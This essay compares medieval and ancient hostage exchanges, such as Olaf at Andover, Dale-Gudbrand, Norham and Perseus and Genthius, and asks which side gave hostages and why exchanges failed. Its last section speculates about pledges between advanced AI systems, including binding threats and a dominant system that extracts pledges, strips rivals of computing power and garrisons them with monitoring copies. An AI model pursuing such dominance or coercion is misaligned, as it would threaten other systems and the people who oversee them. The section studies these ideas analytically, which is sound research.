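Only the English give hostages in Olsson's detailed account, although his chapter summary calls the arrangement an exchange. The word partly fits, because Olaf put himself in Æthelred's power at Andover while his men held the English hostages on board. Lavelle regards these hostages as a practical guarantee of Olaf's safety. Olsson thinks they may also have honoured him, since the Chronicle stresses how respectfully the English treated him on the journey. Nobody knows who the hostages were, so it is hard to judge how great an honour this was.

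The hostages probably did little to secure Olaf's promise to stay away. They were given so that he could travel safely to Andover and back, and there is no sign that he kept them afterwards. He had a better reason to keep his word, because he wanted to rule Norway and soon became its king.

A similar arrangement appears in Dudo of Saint-Quentin's account of the meeting between the Viking leader Rollo and the Frankish king Charles the Simple in 911. Their armies stood on opposite sides of the river Epte, and Rollo received a hostage and oaths for his safety before he went to the king. Dudo wrote several decades later and is unreliable, but he evidently thought a visitor would expect this protection.

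A visiting army might also have to give its hosts a hostage. In Airgíalla, a group of kingdoms in the north of Ireland, an army customarily placed a hostage with the local people at each campsite, unless it included someone they knew well. An army was much stronger than the people whose land it camped on, but it needed lodging and supplies every night, so it had good reason not to frighten them.

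### An overnight exchange in Norway

The Icelandic historian Snorri Sturluson, writing around 1230, describes a short exchange between a king and a much weaker chieftain. In about 1021 King Olaf Haraldsson of Norway was forcing the people of the inland valleys to become Christians and give him their sons as hostages. Dale-Gudbrand, a chieftain who worshipped Thor, sent his son and a band of farmers to fight the king. The farmers fled, and Olaf captured the son but let him go.

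Gudbrand then asked for a truce so that both sides could meet at an assembly. After the first day's debate, his son went home with the king as a hostage, and the king gave Gudbrand a man in return. Both sides met again the next morning. The king had recently held the son as a captive without giving anyone in return, but the son was now a hostage under an agreement.

At the end of the story, one of Olaf's men smashes the statue of Thor, mice, lizards and snakes crawl out, and the farmers accept Christianity. Olsson does not treat the story as realistic, but he thinks the hostages may still reflect genuine custom, because they had no bearing on the conversion that Snorri wanted to celebrate. That is a reasonable argument about custom, but it does not show that this exchange took place. Snorri at least expected his readers to believe that a victorious king would give a man to a local chieftain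 for one night.

### What the weaker side could gain

Olsson argues that giving or exchanging hostages could offer the weaker side a chance to influence a settlement, although historians often treat hostages as a sign of who had power over whom. Giving a few hostages in 994 allowed Æthelred to separate Olaf from his ally Swein. The historian Joseph Lynch, whom Olsson cites, thinks the king wanted to divide his enemies by binding Olaf to himself.

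The best documented of Olsson's Scandinavian exchanges took place in 1064. Harald Hardrada of Norway had defeated Sweyn Estridsson of Denmark in a naval battle two years earlier but had not conquered his kingdom. The kings met at the Göta älv, the river on their border. The Icelandic poet Halli described the meeting in a poem composed at about that time. Farmers from the two sides shouted at each other about the damage they had suffered. Mediators then worked out terms that both armies could accept, and the kings exchanged hostages and swore oaths before witnesses.

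Sweyn received hostages even though he had lost the last major battle. Olsson attributes this partly to the farmers and soldiers, who were tired of the war and restrained both kings. The poem is good evidence for the exchange because Halli was writing for people who remembered the meeting. These were treaty hostages, since they secured a lasting peace and, Olsson thinks, probably stayed indefinitely. Harald died invading England in 1066, so their value as security had little time to fade.

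Olsson also uses a Swedish law from the early 13th century to show how giving hostages could help a province limit a king's power. The Swedes chose the king, who then had to travel through the other provinces to win their acceptance. The Elder Westrogothic Law sets out what happened when he reached Västergötland:

1. The king sent messengers to the provincial assembly.
2. The lawman, who presided over it, appointed four hostages, two from the north of the province and two from the south.
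3. The hostages met the king at a stream on the border. Hostages from the neighbouring province, who had accompanied him that far, testified that he had entered the country lawfully.
4. At the assembly the king swore not to break the province's law, and the lawman and the people then accepted him.

The hostages went only to the king, but the province chose them and decided when he received them. Olsson doubts that they were mainly meant to protect him, because a king who feared for his life would have wanted to choose them himself. Olsson thinks the hostages also confirmed the king's identity to people who had never seen him.

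According to a list of kings attached to the law, Ragnvald Knaphövde rode into the province without hostages in about 1130, and the local people killed him for showing them disrespect. Olsson allows that this may be a legend that served the lawmen's interests. Either way, the story was a warning to later kings that they needed the province's permission to enter.

Västergötland had this influence because it was strong within its own territory, even if the king was stronger in the country as a whole. Other Swedish provinces had lost this advantage by 1528, when Gustav I went to Dalarna to punish a rebellion. He surrounded the assembly with troops and artillery, and a chronicle puts his force at 12,000 to 14,000 men. Olsson is right that hostages could help a weaker side, but they helped most when the stronger side still needed the weaker side's cooperation.

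### The gods' unequal exchange

An exchange could also go wrong because one side thought it had received the worse hostages. In Snorri's *Ynglinga saga*, two families of Norse gods, the Æsir and the Vanir, grew tired of a war that neither could win and made peace by exchanging hostages.

The Vanir gave their best men, the wealthy Njörðr and his son Freyr. The Æsir gave the tall, handsome Hœnir and said he would make an excellent ruler. They also sent Mímir, who was very wise, and in return the Vanir gave Kvasir, the wisest of their own people.

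The Vanir made Hœnir a chieftain at once. He did well as long as Mímir told him what to do, but whenever Mímir was away, Hœnir answered every difficult question with "Let others decide". The Vanir suspected that the Æsir had cheated them. They cut off Mímir's head and sent it to the Æsir, whose leader, Odin, preserved it with herbs and spells so that it could keep advising him.

The Vanir judged Hœnir by how useful he was to them, but his value as security depended on how much the Æsir would mind losing him. The Æsir might have been fond of him even though he was a poor ruler. Still, the Vanir were right to worry about an unequal exchange. If one side gives a hostage it would hardly miss, the other has given full security and received very little.

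Olsson compares Snorri's version with older poems and finds that *Vafþrúðnismál* mentions Njörðr going to the Æsir as a hostage but nobody going to the Vanir. No other source describes the Vanir's complaint or their killing of Mímir, both of which Snorri may have added. The myth is therefore not evidence of how real exchanges ended, but it suggests that a 13th-century Icelander could imagine a peace in which the two sides disagreed about what their hostages were worth.

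Olsson sees the story as depicting an ideal peace, in which each side gains knowledge from the other's hostages. This reading fits the Æsir, who made Njörðr and Freyr priests and learned magic from Njörðr's daughter Freyja. It fits the Vanir less well, because they gave up Kvasir and were left with Hœnir.

### Why short promises were easier to keep

Two sides that exchanged hostages for one night had no time to find out whether the hostages would make good rulers. They also had less reason to send someone unimportant, because a short stay added little risk. If ten years abroad adds a one-in-ten risk of death for a boy, two days at the same rate adds a risk of about one in 18,000. Antony could hand his son over to Caesar's assassins for a short time much more easily than he could send him away for years.

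It was also easier to tell whether a short agreement had been kept. Everyone could see whether Olaf had come back from Andover, whereas treaty partners could argue for years about whether a raid or a late payment counted as a breach. The balance of power was less likely to shift in a few days, and the people who made the agreement would probably still be alive when it ended.

The threat of retaliation was also more believable at a meeting than in a treaty exchange, where a holder who killed a hostage to punish a raid put his own people in danger. At a meeting, the breach everyone feared was the murder of the visitor. If Æthelred had killed Olaf, the men on the ships would have been angry, close at hand, and without a leader to protect by sparing the English hostages.

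These advantages are hard to measure because ancient authors seldom recorded what happened to truce hostages. Treachery could also gain a side a great deal, since one murder at a meeting might decide a war.

The holder could also cheat. In 1518 Christian II of Denmark, who was fighting the Swedish regent, Sten Sture the Younger, agreed to negotiate near Stockholm. The Swedes gave him hostages for his safety, including the young nobleman Gustav Eriksson Vasa. Christian had guaranteed the hostages' safety in a sealed letter, but he stayed away from the meeting and took them to Denmark.

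The fullest account Olsson uses is a chronicle written to glorify Gustav, so its portrait of Christian is hostile. In it, Gustav insists after escaping to Lübeck that he was a hostage, not a prisoner, because nobody had captured him in battle.

In both 994 and 1518, the men holding the hostages could sail away with them. But Olaf had gone ashore to meet Æthelred, so his men had a strong reason to wait for him. Christian received his hostages before putting himself in the Swedes' power, which he never did. The Swedes could have reduced this risk by keeping the hostages on shore until he landed.

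## Why most hostages went to the stronger side and why exchanges broke down

Christian II could carry the Swedish hostages off to Denmark in 1518 because the Swedes apparently held none of his people. Hostage holders had the same freedom under most recorded treaties. The table compares eight agreements in which only one side is recorded as giving hostages with eight in which both sides gave them.

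| Agreement | Relative strength | Who gave | What they promised | Intended length | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carthage and Rome, 201 BC | Rome stronger | Carthage | Peace terms, 50 yearly payments | Not recorded | Rome probably returned the last hostages in about 152 or 151 BC |
| Aetolian League and Rome, 189 BC | Rome stronger | The League | Peace terms, six yearly payments | Six years | The League kept its terms |
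| Carthage and Rome, 149 BC | Rome far stronger | Carthage | Obedience to the consuls | None stated | Carthage refused the last order and Rome destroyed it |
| Northumbria and Mercia, by 655 | Mercia stronger | Northumbria | Not recorded | Not recorded | Penda attacked and died in battle |
| Ceolwulf and the Danes, 874 | Danes far stronger | Ceolwulf | Obedience, military service | Indefinite | The Danes took part of his kingdom in 877 |
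| The Danes and Alfred, 876 | Unclear | The Danes, perhaps Alfred too | To leave Wessex soon | Not recorded | The Danes broke it |
| The Danes and Alfred, 878 | Alfred stronger | The Danes | To leave Wessex, Guthrum's baptism | Not recorded | The Danes kept it |
| The English and Swein, 1013 | Swein stronger | The English | Submission | Indefinite | The English recalled Æthelred and Cnut maimed the hostages |
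| King Ping and Zheng, before 720 BC | King higher in rank but weak | Both | Presumably office and loyalty | Indefinite | The king died and Zheng raided the royal domain |
| Perseus and Genthius, 168 BC | Perseus stronger | Both | Alliance, 300 talents | Probably the war | Perseus withheld most of the silver and Rome beat both |
| The Italian allies, 91 BC | No dominant member | Each other | Joint revolt | Probably the war | Rome discovered the plan and later won |
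| The Helvetii and the Sequani, 58 BC | Roughly equal | Both | Safe passage, no damage | The march | Both apparently kept it |
| Jovian and Shapur, 363 | Persia ahead | Both | Safe withdrawal, surrender of cities | Probably weeks | Both carried it out |
| Edmund and Cnut, 1016 | Cnut ahead | Both | A meeting, perhaps the partition | Not recorded | Edmund died within weeks and Cnut took everything |
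| Edward and Godwin, 1051 | Evenly matched at first | Both | To keep the peace until a hearing | Probably weeks | Godwin lost his support and fled |
| Harald and Sweyn, 1064 | Neither could conquer the other | Both | Lasting peace | Probably indefinite | Harald died invading England in 1066 |

The weaker side gave the hostages in seven of the eight one-way agreements. In the eighth, at Wareham in 876, it is unclear which side was stronger. Among the exchanges, only Perseus clearly cheated his partner, though Zheng arguably did too. These agreements are well recorded but not a representative sample, so the share that failed is weak evidence of how often such agreements failed in general, though individual cases can still be counterexamples to an explanation.

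### Why the weaker side gave

The weaker side usually had more to lose if talks failed. If both versions of the Anglo-Saxon Chronicle are right, this explains why King Edward gave Godwin hostages in 1051 but refused him any once Godwin's men had begun to desert. The desertions had changed each man's prospects in a battle, but the quarrel was the same.

The weaker side's prospects do not explain the agreement of 44 BC. Caesar's assassins were surrounded on a hill, but they obtained the sons of Antony and Lepidus as hostages by refusing to leave it.

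Losers also tended to make promises in peace talks that took years to keep. The Aetolian League owed Rome money for six years and gave hostages for the same length of time, while Rome ended the war at once. Historians cannot tell from most treaties whether the loser gave hostages because it was weak or because it had made long-term promises, since defeat brought both.

Contracts with mercenaries help to separate the two, because a powerful employer might pay only after the fighting. In an anecdote in *The Termination of Hostageship*, Antigonus Monophthalmus, one of Alexander the Great's generals, hired some Gauls and gave them Macedonians as hostages for their pay. After the battle the Gauls demanded more money and threatened the hostages. Antigonus told them to send their most trusted men for the gold, seized these men, traded them for the Macedonians and paid the original sum. Walker doubts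 that the story is reliable, but the Gauls who came to fight for Perseus wanted hostages as well as gold, so the practice is credible.

Hostages also secured the unpaid part of Richard I of England's ransom. The ransom was set at 150,000 marks in 1193, during his captivity in Germany, and he had to pay 100,000 before his release. According to The Magna Carta Project, a research site on the English charter of 1215, the emperor was to receive 60 hostages for the 30,000 marks still due to him, and the duke of Austria seven for his 20,000.

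Under the Treaty of Norham in 1209, however, King John of England made a promise for the future but is not recorded as giving hostages to guarantee it. William I of Scotland sent him hostages and two of his daughters, Margaret and Isabella. Katherine Weikert explains in a chapter on the princesses that both were supposed to marry John's sons, Margaret by 1217. Neither marriage had taken place by 1215. Their brother Alexander demanded the marriages in 1220. Instead, Margaret married Hubert de Burgh, the king's chief minister, in 1221, and Isabella married the nobleman Roger Bigod in 1225, both men of lower rank than John had promised.

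The party that acts first therefore needs security for the other's promise, but whether it can insist on that security depends on its alternatives. The Gauls could have gone home before the battle if Antigonus had refused to give hostages. William was dealing with a king strong enough to treat him as a vassal, so he had much less room to refuse.

### Garrisons, rank and one-sided records

Hostages could also be cheaper than garrisons, which explains why Swein wanted them from every shire in 1013, when his army could not occupy all of England at once. But cost does not explain why Agathocles, the ruler of Syracuse, paid for both in southern Italy, where his garrison guarded the hostages of the Bruttians, a local people. The Bruttians overwhelmed the garrison, recovered their hostages and freed themselves from his rule. Saving money also gave a ruler no reason to refuse to give a hostage in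 return, since he could give one and still avoid the cost of a garrison.

Concern for rank gave a stronger ruler a reason not to give hostages. Bennett and Weikert argue that taking hostages created a new hierarchy as well as displaying one, and they cite King John's display of his Scottish hostages at a feast in 1213. That display would have been less convincing if John had sent a son to Scotland.

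But rulers who claimed higher rank also gave hostages when they did so because they had become weak. King Ping gave a son to his own vassal, and after 840 Frankish rulers gave hostages to Vikings, although their father had taken hostages from the Danes. Rank probably made strong rulers less willing to give hostages, but it did not enable weak rulers to refuse.

Victors' records may also make submission look more common than it was. The Chronicle, for example, may have left out hostages that Alfred gave the Danes in 876 or 877. This bias cannot explain its entry for 1013, where English writers record that their own side gave hostages to a foreign conqueror and mention none in return. Bede, a Northumbrian, similarly recorded that a Northumbrian king's son was a hostage in Mercia. The Chronicle's writers and Bede had reason to mention any hostages they knew the other side had given, although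 Bede also wanted to emphasise the odds against Oswiu.

A giver could also exaggerate how little choice it had. After Rome defeated Perseus, envoys from the Thracian king Cotys claimed that Cotys had helped Perseus only because Perseus had forced him to give hostages. The Senate replied that giving the hostages was evidence against Cotys. It still sent his captured son home without a ransom, which cost Rome no money and left Cotys obliged to it.

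### Parks's objection to a simple power account

The historian Annette Parks (1996) finds that medieval people gave hostages not only under military pressure but also to secure alliances, promise neutrality or loyalty, and protect negotiations. She objects to treating hostage giving as a "straightforward power transaction", in which the militarily stronger side demands hostages and the threat to them makes the other side behave, because medieval sources often do not support that account. She adds that a betrothal or political marriage could be used to detain a woman, much as a hostage agreement detained a man.

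The Treaty of Norham fits her argument well. William's daughters gave John a hold over Scotland, but William was bargaining for more than peace, since one of them would have become queen of England if John had kept his promise.

In 1212 Renaud, count of Boulogne, made an alliance with King John and agreed to give him hostages, including his own wife and ten children of his leading followers. According to The Magna Carta Project, John accepted the unusual condition that he would return the hostages if Renaud served him faithfully for four years. John had reason to offer good terms because he wanted Renaud's help. A weaker ally could therefore bargain over how long his hostages would stay, even if he received none himself.

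Parks's objection is strongest against the claim that hostages ensured obedience, which the 35 revolts Walker cites also contradict. It is weaker against the claim that relative strength decided which side gave hostages. John is not recorded as giving any in 1209 or 1212, although the agreements had different purposes. Power probably explains who received hostages better than it explains why people made agreements or whether they kept them.

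### Why exchanges failed

Many of the problems that ended hostage exchanges also ended agreements in which only one side gave hostages, so these problems are not evidence that exchanges were more fragile.

A shift in power let Edward exile Godwin in 1051. Another encouraged the settled Danes to break their promises to Alfred after new armies landed in 892, even though only the Danes had given hostages. But a shift in power does not explain why Perseus cheated Genthius just as the Romans were breaking into Macedonia, because Perseus was getting weaker and needed his ally more than before.

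The death of a ruler unsettled King Ping's exchange and the one between Edmund and Cnut. Swein's death also unsettled the one-way submission of 1013, even though his son still held the hostages. A ruler's death did not always release a hostage, however. The younger Aratus, the son of an Achaean leader, stayed at the Macedonian court after King Antigonus Doson died.

Exchanges may still be more exposed to deaths, because both rulers are givers. If either dies, his successor may care less about the hostage. In a one-way agreement, only one ruler's death has this effect. Suppose each ruler has a 5 per cent chance of dying in any year. The chance that at least one giver dies within five years is then about 23 per cent for a one-way agreement and 40 per cent for an exchange. This would be a disadvantage for long exchanges, but it cannot explain what happened to Genthius, because both he and Perseus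 were alive when Perseus withheld his silver.

Outsiders interfered with both exchanges. Rome defeated Perseus and Genthius, and a Roman agent noticed the young hostage from Asculum. But outsiders also freed hostages when only one side had given them. In 302 BC the general Prepelaus captured Ephesus and sent home the Rhodian hostages whom his enemy Demetrius Poliorcetes had taken two years earlier. In 209 BC Scipio captured Cartagena, where the Carthaginians kept their Iberian hostages, and released them once their tribes had agreed to support Rome.

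Walker finds that Rome regularly freed hostages held by other states because this weakened the holders and won the gratitude of those who had given the hostages. A dominant holder may even have been more vulnerable to such losses, since it often kept hostages from many peoples in one place and could lose them all in a single defeat.

The lack of a common authority cannot by itself explain why some agreements between independent rulers failed and others did not, since it applied to all of them. No authority could make Perseus pay Genthius, but Jovian and Shapur also had no authority above them, and they carried out their agreement.

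Jenny Benham (2022), in *International law in Europe, 700-1200*, also argues that medieval rulers recognised rules that helped to settle disputes, and that they obeyed most of these rules consistently. If she is right, exchanging hostages was not their only protection against a broken promise. But even a rule that both sides accept leaves the victim with few options if the other side is determined to break it.

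Unequal hostages are a problem only in exchanges. Perseus gave Genthius courtiers' sons as hostages, which may have made it easier for Perseus to keep the silver. In 363, though, the Persian hostages probably outranked the Roman ones, and both sides kept their promises during the withdrawal. An unequal exchange could therefore work if the side giving the less valuable hostages had other reasons to keep the agreement.

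The other problem peculiar to exchanges is that each side might fear for the hostage it had given. In the earlier model, this fear made a threat to harm the other side's hostage much less believable. It may explain why the Zhou court did not harm Duke Zhuang's son after the grain raids, since a Zhou prince was in Zheng. But in 522 BC Duke Yuan of Song killed the three hostages he held while the rebels still had his heir.

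No surviving account of the exchanges in the table records a holder showing mercy because he feared for his own hostage. Mercy alone is poor evidence of that fear, because medieval holders rarely executed hostages even when they had given none of their own. The fear is plausible, but the model's assumption that deterrence falls steeply remains a guess.

### The equals who needed hostages

Exchanges may have failed often because the rulers who made them were already likely to fight. Equals who trusted each other could make peace without hostages, so the agreements that included hostages were probably the riskiest from the start.

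Suppose 100 pairs of equals make peace. Sixty pairs trust each other and give no hostages, and six of them later break the peace. Of the other 40 pairs, 24 would break it without hostages, but they exchange hostages and only 12 do. A historian who compared the two groups would find that 30 per cent of the exchanges failed, against 10 per cent of the agreements without hostages. Exchanging hostages would look dangerous even though it had halved the number of breaches among the pairs that did it.

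Most of the exchanges in the table fit this objection. Jovian and Shapur had armies in the field, Edmund and Cnut had just fought a major battle, and Edward and Godwin were close to fighting one. King Ping's exchange fits less well. Duke Zhuang distrusted the king but still served as his minister, and there is no sign that they were about to go to war. The exchange itself may have done harm by weakening the king's authority, as Lü Zuqian thought.

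One-way agreements that lasted may have done so because the side holding the hostages had a much larger army. The Aetolians kept their promises for six years, but they had just lost a war to Rome and could expect to lose another, so it is unclear how much the hostages contributed.

Givers who recovered their hostages before rebelling provide better evidence. In 441 or 440 BC the Samians took their hostages back from the island of Lemnos, where Athens had left them, and only then declared the Athenians their enemies. Walker infers that a failed rescue would have prevented an open break. In 313 BC Asander, the governor of Caria in Asia Minor, secretly recovered his brother from Antigonus and appealed to Antigonus's rivals for help.

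The Samians and Asander faced a powerful army whether or not their relatives were hostages, so the rescues suggest that holding hostages gave the stronger side some leverage beyond its army. After the rescues, however, military force decided the outcome. Athens recaptured Samos after a long siege and took hostages again, while Antigonus annexed Caria. Agathocles, by contrast, did not try to reconquer the Bruttians after they freed their hostages, and they stayed independent of him.

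Two alliances come closer to a direct comparison of one-way giving and exchange. Cleomenes III of Sparta, who was fighting Macedon and the Achaean League, gave his mother and two sons to Ptolemy III of Egypt in return for aid. Walker mentions no Egyptian hostages in Sparta. Because Ptolemy held his family, Cleomenes could not make a separate peace with Macedon. Ptolemy nevertheless failed to send money to pay the soldiers, and this contributed to the Spartan defeat at Sellasia.

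Genthius held hostages from Perseus, but Perseus still withheld the silver. Like Cleomenes, Genthius was already committed to war when a richer king failed to pay him. Exchanging hostages gave Genthius no visible advantage over Cleomenes, but it did not cause his problem either. Two cases cannot settle whether exchanges worked better, but they suggest that whether payment came before the ally committed to war mattered more than whether hostages went one way or both.

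Cleomenes later fled to Alexandria, where Ptolemy III's successor kept the Spartans as virtual prisoners. Cleomenes died trying to break out, and the Egyptians killed his mother and sons, who were in Egypt because he had given them as hostages to an ally who had not kept his own promise.

### Equals who relied on oaths and land

Agreements between equals who did not exchange hostages would provide a better comparison. Benham's earlier book, *Peacemaking in the Middle Ages*, covers peacemaking in the lands of Henry II of England and his sons and in Denmark, mainly in the late 12th and early 13th centuries. According to a review of the book in *Reviews in History*, rulers of equal rank often met on islands, bridges or boats so that neither had to enter the other's land, while an inferior ruler usually had to go to his superior.

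Oaths were everywhere but were never enough on their own. Rulers tended to replace hostages with territorial sureties, which were pledges of land. Benham connects this change with the rise of Roman law. The reviewer thinks the idea has some merit but that the book leaves it undeveloped.

A wronged ruler could take pledged land without hurting anyone's child, so in the earlier model he should be more likely to act after a breach than if he held a hostage. But he might also want to keep the land even if the other side had kept its word, a weakness that silver pledges shared. Written law could help by defining when the land was forfeited, provided that both sides respected it. The spread of land pledges is consistent with doubts about hostages, but rulers could also have switched to land because they had better legal tools.

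*King Alfred's Peace Making Strategies with the Vikings* (2025) argues that governments had little power to enforce promises, especially between kingdoms of similar strength, so people relied on oaths backed by the fear of divine punishment. In its account, Alfred thought that exchanging hostages and a simple promise would not make Guthrum's army leave, so he wanted the Danes to swear on something they held sacred. They swore on their holy ring at Wareham in 876 and broke the agreement anyway. Oaths may have worked better between rulers who shared a religion.

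Benham also warns against judging treaties by hindsight. In 1177 Henry II and Louis VII of France settled some disputes but continued to argue and even fight over others. They avoided a general war, and Benham thinks both kings saw this as a reasonable result. She makes a similar case for the Treaty of Le Goulet between King John and Philip II of France.

By this standard, some of the exchanges in the table did better than their endings suggest. The hostages in 1051 helped Edward and Godwin avoid a battle that men on both sides feared, and those in 1016 helped two exhausted kings stop fighting, although exile or death came later. But the standard can be too generous, because almost any agreement that delayed a war would count as a success. King Ping presumably wanted an arrangement that would outlast a change of king, but his did not.

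Equality could also be less clear than the meeting place suggested. In 1023 advisers to the German emperor Henry II and Robert II of France wanted the two rulers to meet on an island or on boats in the river Meuse. Henry crossed to Robert's side instead, and Robert returned the visit the next day. The reviewer suggests that Henry was subtly asserting his superiority. A confident ruler could make a gesture that would have made another ruler look weak, so historians cannot tell from ceremonies alone whether two rulers were equals.

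### A fairer comparison

A fair test of hostage exchange would compare pairs of rulers who were about equally strong and had similar reasons to distrust each other, where some pairs exchanged hostages and others used only oaths or land. If the exchanges failed more often than the other agreements within the same number of years, that would count against exchanging hostages. If the failure rates were similar, the danger of war would better explain why exchanges broke down.

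The 12th-century treaties between kings are a promising place to look. *Peace among equals* (Pascua 2008) compares treaty clauses from this period and connects them with the growing power of kings over their territories and people. But Benham thinks far more treaties were made than survive, and many are known only from chronicles. A historian would also have to judge how much two rulers distrusted each other without using a later war between them as evidence, because that would assume the answer.

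To test whether fear for their own hostage kept holders from punishing breaches, historians could compare how holders responded while the other side still had him with how they responded after he had died, escaped or gone home. If they punished breaches more often once the other side no longer had him, this would be good evidence that exchanging hostages weakened both sides' threats.

Agreements in which the stronger side had to pay or act last are the most useful for explaining which side gave hostages. If stronger rulers regularly gave hostages in such cases, the order in which the two sides carried out their promises must have mattered as well as strength. Antigonus's deal with the Gauls supports this idea, but Norham is evidence against it. Mercenary contracts and wartime subsidies would probably provide more examples than peace treaties.

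The influence of hostages can be separated from that of armies only in cases where a holder lost one but kept the other. The Iberians changed sides after Carthage lost their hostages in 209 BC, but this case does not separate the two influences. Scipio had obtained the hostages by capturing Cartagena, so Carthage lost a city at the same time, and the Iberians had a Roman army nearby to protect them.

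## Pledges between AI systems: exchanged by peers or extracted by the strongest

Advanced AI systems may one day have to make agreements with each other that, like those between premodern rulers, no authority can enforce. A system, or the company or government that runs it, could then make its promise more believable by placing something it needs in the other side's power. The history of hostages can suggest which side would give pledges and when, but such agreements between advanced AI systems are still hypothetical, so there are no cases to check the answer against.

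### What an AI system could pledge

AI systems could most obviously pledge computing power, money or access, such as control of an account or a data centre. These are more like silver than a king's son, because the holder could use them and so would have a reason to break the deal and keep them.

A copy of the system itself would be a weaker pledge, even though it looks more like a hostage. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that software is easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the cost of training a system over millions of copies. A company that still had the original would lose almost nothing if a rival deleted one copy. While holding the copy, the rival could run it for its own purposes or search it for weaknesses.

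Giving pledges to a neutral party, as Greek states did when they entrusted hostages to a third state, would reduce the temptation to keep a useful one. Software can already fill part of this role. According to the abstract of *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, a 2023 workshop paper, people use cryptographic devices that commit them to an action, and these devices can coordinate trading programs and other algorithmic agents with large sums at stake. Such a device could hold a deposit from each side and destroy it after a breach, so that neither side profits from the other's loss. This would work for a promise to pay, which the device could check itself, but a promise not to train a stronger system in secret would still need inspectors.

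### Peers that need credible promises

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research programme on preventing conflict between AI systems powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It draws on Fearon's work on war and treats the difficulty of making credible promises as one of the two most plausible reasons why rational parties would fight. The other is that each side has private information and a motive to misrepresent it.

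AI systems might solve the first problem in a way no king could, by reading each other's code. Clifton describes a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program that can see the other player's program. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither gains by switching to another, and they cooperate without any pledge. This depends on each program controlling what its player does. If two robots choose by pressing buttons, one robot's program may output "cooperate" while its finger presses the other button.

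Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, considers systems none of which has a decisive advantage, and doubts that they could read each other so easily. Developers currently make systems more capable mainly by training them in large, complex environments, and the resulting systems may be as hard to understand as a brain. A system could also arrange something in its surroundings before letting others inspect it.

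A record of honest dealing is weak evidence too if the stakes keep rising. A system planning to cheat later would still behave well while little was at stake. Once it could eliminate its rivals, it would expect few future dealings in which its reputation mattered.

Leskelä considers several substitutes. The systems could jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them to judge whether a promise is sincere, although running it might take more resources than the agreements are worth. They could also use go-betweens: if A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have worked together, A and C can deal through B. Dumnorix was a similar go-between for the Helvetii and the Sequani in 58 BC, but the two peoples still wanted hostages.

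Pledges would be most useful where AI systems cannot tell what each other intends, because the holder could rely instead on knowing what the giver would lose by breaking its word. This is an inference from the hostage cases, and it depends on the holder being able to detect a breach.

Pledges might be useful in a case Clifton adapts from Powell. Two countries dispute a territory that can't be divided, and they agree on each side's chance of winning a war, perhaps because both trust the same simulator. They could avoid the losses of a war by having the simulator pick a winner at random with those odds.

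Suppose the territory is worth 10, the stronger side would win two wars in three, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 2. Fighting is then worth 4.7 on average to the stronger side and 1.3 to the weaker, while the draw is worth 6.7 and 3.3. Both should prefer the draw, but the loser gets nothing and could still fight. The stronger side would therefore need to post a pledge whose expected loss was at least 4.7, against 1.3 for the weaker, so its promise needs more security, as in the earlier model.

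Pledges would not help with every failure between AI systems. Hammond and colleagues list difficulties with commitment and trust as one of seven risk factors. They also distinguish conflict from miscoordination, in which systems fail despite sharing a goal. In one of their experiments, two copies of GPT-3.5, an older language model, had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. Without special training, the copies failed in 2 of 40 simulations. After the researchers trained one on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones, the copies failed in 31 of 40. Neither copy was cheating, so making them forfeit a pledge would only have punished a misunderstanding.

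### Pledges that a program forfeits

Medieval hostage holders often spared their hostages after a breach, and in an exchange they might also fear for the hostages they had given. A program could remove that hesitation by holding the pledge itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, suggests that such systems might deploy subordinate agents bound to instructions that others can audit. Such an agent could enforce the forfeit after a breach even if the system that deployed it no longer wanted it to.

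If forfeiture were certain, exchanges would require much smaller pledges. In the earlier example of two equals who feared for their own hostages, the pledge each side needed would fall from 70 to 7.

It would also remove the chance to correct a mistake. If a device has a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly detecting a breach, an honest giver has about a 40 per cent chance of losing its pledge within ten years. Leskelä mentions nuclear forces that came close to launching by mistake because of unforeseen details such as unusual weather. Losing a deposit would do far less harm, but the giver might mistake the loss for an attack.

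The ability to make binding commitments can cause conflict. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which each driver gains by throwing out the steering wheel first, but both crash if they do it at the same time. Two AI systems could likewise each commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives way. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that parties could lock in incompatible demands.

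Leskelä expects credible promises to cooperate to be easier to make than credible threats, because a threat's target has little reason to help verify it. Simple automatic devices are an exception because they suit destructive threats well. A pledge is an unusual threat because the giver consents to it and wants the other side to believe it. Two peers would both have reason to check the device holding their deposits.

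### A system that could dictate terms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a different outcome, in which one system gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it take control of the world. Clifton thinks a single dominant actor seems at first sight to make conflict less likely, at least once it is dominant, but doubts that the question is so simple, because scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are safest.

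In most recorded treaties the stronger side received hostages and gave none. A dominant AI system might likewise extract pledges from the others, but it would have less use for them than Rome did. If it could inspect the other systems, it could stop a revolt before it began. If it could take away their computing power, they could not revolt, and if it absorbed them, no other systems would be left to give pledges.

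A dominant system could also make as many copies of a monitoring program as it needed. These copies would serve as a garrison while using few resources, which would remove one of the main practical reasons for taking hostages, the expense of keeping a garrison.

Pledges are more likely while one system is ahead but cannot yet control the others. It might be able to demand a share of their computing power as a pledge long before it could search every data centre. In 149 BC Carthage gave Rome hostages and then its weapons, which left it less able to resist Rome's next demand. A weaker system that pledged its computing power would hand over hostages and weapons together, and would run the same risk.

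The weaker side might still accept if it thought a later attack unlikely, but a system that could not read its rival's intentions would find this as hard to judge as Carthage did.

### How evenly matched the leading systems are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 models that held the top score between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each.

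These figures make the leading companies look more evenly matched than they were, because the model that took the lead often came from the company that already held it. By Epoch's scores and release dates, four OpenAI models led in turn, from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 Pro in October, before Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November. OpenAI was ahead for about seven months, though none of the four models led for more than 61 days.

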